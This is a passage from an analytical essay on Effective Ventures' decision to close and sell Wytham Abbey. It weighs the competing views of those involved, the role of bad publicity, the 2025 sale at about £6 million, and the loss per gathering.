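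Daniel found the venue's future a much closer call. He saw reasons to expect lower costs and greater benefits, but not enough of either. The number of bedrooms and bathrooms limited the events and audiences the house suited. With 27 bedrooms and 18 bathrooms, some guests had to share a bathroom when the house was full, which may have put off the busy senior people the organisers most wanted to attract. Some organisations might also avoid the abbey because of its bad press, although several of these wanted to keep their distance from effective altruism in general. He ranked publicity among his ten most important considerations, but not in the top three.

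Effective Ventures still had to decide whether to keep the building and find someone else to pay for the events. Daniel compared the likely returns on property and shares, reviewed price changes for similar buildings, and estimated the rent the charity was giving up. He also asked whether donors concerned with catastrophic risks already held too little property, in which case an unusual house might have helped spread their risk. He concluded that keeping the abbey would cost more than any realistic new funder or change of plan could make up for.

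Daniel's comment is the most detailed public account of the decision, but it doesn't include his estimates, so outsiders can't tell how much he valued a workshop that would not otherwise have happened, or how many such workshops he counted. This kind of information mattered to others in the movement, including one reader who had asked for it while considering renting or buying a venue near Berlin.

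### Cotton-Barratt's second look

Cotton-Barratt had considered the purchase a clear-cut good idea. After the closure, he wrote that he had underestimated staff and maintenance costs, and that the venue had hosted somewhat fewer really excellent events than he had hoped. He was glad that many of the gatherings had happened and thought several were great. He wasn't sure whether a much cheaper version of the project could have worked.

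Even so, he doubted that closing was the right decision. He thought the team was getting better at running the house and supporting strong workshop leaders, and that a growing community would supply more good events. His best guess was that keeping the venue open would look unwise from 2026 but quite wise by the early 2030s. He acknowledged that he could easily be wrong, that Open Philanthropy might reasonably use a different standard, and that the pace of AI progress complicated the forecast.

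At the FY24 level of spending, keeping the venue open from May 2024 until the start of 2031 would have cost about £6.4 million, excluding the roof and the return on the capital. The venue did not host gatherings more often in FY24 than in FY23, so any improvement must have been in their quality or in how smoothly the team ran them. Cotton-Barratt was well placed to judge both, but he was judging his own idea.

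### Whether bad publicity decided the matter

Before Daniel explained his evaluation, Oliver Habryka, who heads the company that runs the Lighthaven venue, Lightcone Infrastructure, had argued that the real reason for the sale was reputation. He had spoken to people close to the decision, and they seemed to him much more interested in publicity than in the abbey's cost-effectiveness. He accepted that reputation deserves some weight, but he thought a movement that claims to choose whatever helps most should not abandon good projects because they look bad. He compared the sale to GiveWell leaving its most cost-effective charity off its list of recommendations because donors found sanitation disgusting.

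One commenter thought the comparison with GiveWell failed because people rely on GiveWell for unbiased recommendations, and bending them for appearances would defeat its purpose. The commenter argued that a venue exists to help other work attract people and money, so it fails if it repels them. The commenter also suspected that organisers who had lost funding resented having to defend "the castle". Another asked why anyone trying to do good should ignore damage that makes doing good harder. Habryka answered that optimising for appearances gives people worse incentives and makes them reason less honestly, and that this matters just as much for projects that support other work.

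Cotton-Barratt took a middle position. He thought that appearances should influence decisions but not drive them, and that they had not driven this one.

The best public evidence for Habryka's view was Berger's regret about the grant. Berger wrote that he should have objected to it when he was co-chief executive. He had seen little risk to Open Philanthropy itself, and had not foreseen that a building people could mock as a castle would become a symbol of hypocrisy and hurt many who had nothing to do with it. It troubled him less that the grant fell below the new funding bar, because he thought a funder is too cautious if it never makes grants that it would later reject when money is short. One reader of Berger's review praised him for acknowledging a mistake, while Habryka inferred from the review that a moderately favourable cost-effectiveness estimate would not have saved the venue.

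Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the harm had already happened by 2024, so Berger could wish that the charity had never bought the house and still support running it. This is a good point, since closing the venue could not undo a controversy that refusing the grant in 2021 would have prevented.

Daniel's account supports Habryka more than his ranking suggests. Daniel wrote that if the abbey had looked better, he would have spent more time on the wider effects of its reputation and would probably have found them a moderately strong reason against funding it. He also expected Open Philanthropy's leaders, and possibly its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, to examine a favourable recommendation unusually closely. That expectation probably affected how long he spent looking for changes that might rescue the project.

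Habryka later said more broadly, in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that Open Philanthropy could then fund only projects that were obviously safe for his reputation. The timing fits the evaluation of the abbey. But one of the hosts called the episode "pretty one sided", and Habryka was describing the foundation from outside.

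The abbey probably failed on cost alone once the bar had risen. Had it narrowly passed, its reputation might well have closed it anyway.

Jan Kulveit, the ACS organiser who had praised the active inference retreat, also thought that keeping the house might have been better. He warned others not to conclude from the sale that permanent venues are a bad idea. He suspected that publicity had carried too much weight, and noted that hardly anyone criticised groups for renting venues, even when these cost more per person. This suggests that many critics cared more about the idea of a manor house than about the price of events, though it does not show that the house was good value. Kulveit also wondered whether the movement's leaders preferred plainer buildings, and called its recent California conference hall dystopian. Another attendee replied that the hall had been comfortable, professional and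 good for chance encounters.

Kulveit had defended the purchase during the original controversy, in a comment on *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*. He pointed out that other people had independently decided to buy venues in the San Francisco Bay Area and near Prague. Their decisions are some evidence that the idea was reasonable at the time, but all of these buyers were planning on FTX's money lasting. His own organisation sponsored the Prague project with money from FTX.

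### The sale

Effective Ventures put the abbey on the market in May 2024 at roughly the price it had paid, but found no buyer at that price. In 2025, on the advice of Savills and the property consultants Knight Frank, it cut the guide price to just under £6 million, and it completed the sale on 11 November. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) reported a sale price of £6 million in its accounts, while Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported £5.95 million and did not name the buyer.

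The loss on the purchase price was about £8.9 million, or 60 per cent. The charity's write-down of £8.6 million is a little smaller because it had already deducted some depreciation.

Habryka had predicted that closing the venue before finding a buyer would mean either a long vacancy or a very large discount. The house stood empty for 18 months and still sold at a very large discount, for about the price of the cheapest property the organisers had rejected in their original search.

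This bears out his forecast about the sale, but not necessarily his view that a more patient seller would have done much better. The charity did not rush the sale, as it asked for the full price for months before cutting it. It blamed a weaker market for country estates, and said that waiting for a recovery would have meant speculating on property instead of concentrating on its mission. In *Guy Raveh's quick takes*, Raveh objected that British property prices in general had not fallen. General prices are a poor guide to the value of a 27-bedroom listed house, but the market alone probably doesn't explain a 60 per cent fall in under four years. Effective Ventures probably paid too much in 2022, accepted too little in 2025, or both.

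The charity also had reasons to sell that were unrelated to embarrassment. In November 2023, it decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations, after which it expected to wind down. By June 2024, its free reserves were £1.3 million in deficit, which Effective Ventures described as temporary because it had property for sale. A year later, the abbey made up 99 per cent of the charity's unrestricted funds. An organisation in that position would probably not want to wait years for the right buyer.

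Habryka's suggestion that the venue keep running until someone bought it looks stronger. Staying open for those 18 months would have cost roughly £1.2 million to £1.5 million more than leaving the house empty. At two gatherings a month, that is about £30,000 to £40,000 each, in the lower half of Zabel's usual range for renting. But the team would have had to keep its staff and take bookings without knowing when the house would sell. One commenter worried that bookings would put off buyers, though Habryka thought buyers of such houses usually expect to wait about six months.

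Effective Ventures first promised the proceeds to "high-impact charities". In May 2024, it added that it would spend some of the money on its own general costs, explaining that it considered itself a high-impact charity. When it completed the sale, it repeated this plan but did not say how much each recipient would get. As Zabel had expected, the money could replace some future grants to Effective Ventures, but the sale raised about £9 million less than the house had cost.

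### The loss per gathering

Supporters of the purchase often called the house an investment that put only a few million at risk. Even in 2024, one commenter guessed that the whole project would cost between $1 million and $4 million. The loss on the building alone was more than twice the higher figure. A reasonable investment can turn out badly, but the supporters were too confident about the resale price.

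The loss comes to about £156,000 for each of the roughly 57 gatherings, or nearly £180,000 excluding the seven trial groups. The total cost rises to about £15 million, or £260,000 per gathering, after adding the £3.2 million that the charity spent on running and repairing the venue, roughly £260,000 for looking after the empty house, and a forgone return of 5 per cent a year on the purchase price. Hiring the most expensive venues in Zabel's usual range for all 57 would have cost about £4.3 million. In hindsight, the project was worth its cost only if the events that the abbey made possible or improved were worth over £10 million more than what rented venues could have offered.

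The resale price of Wytham Abbey is no evidence of how good the events held there were, since a higher price would not have made them more useful.

The loss per gathering also depends heavily on when the charity sold the building and how long the venue ran. The next table spreads the loss on it over different periods, assuming the venue kept hosting about 27 gatherings a year.

| Sale price | 25 months (57 gatherings) | 5 years (137 gatherings) | 10 years (274 gatherings) |
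|---|---:|---:|---:|
| £6 million | £156,000 | £65,000 | £32,000 |
| £10 million | £86,000 | £36,000 | £18,000 |
| £14.9 million | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The venue closed after 25 months, so the very large loss on its sale was spread over very few events. If it had run for ten years, the loss per event would have been four-fifths lower, even at the same sale price, but staff, food and repairs would have cost roughly another £1 million a year.
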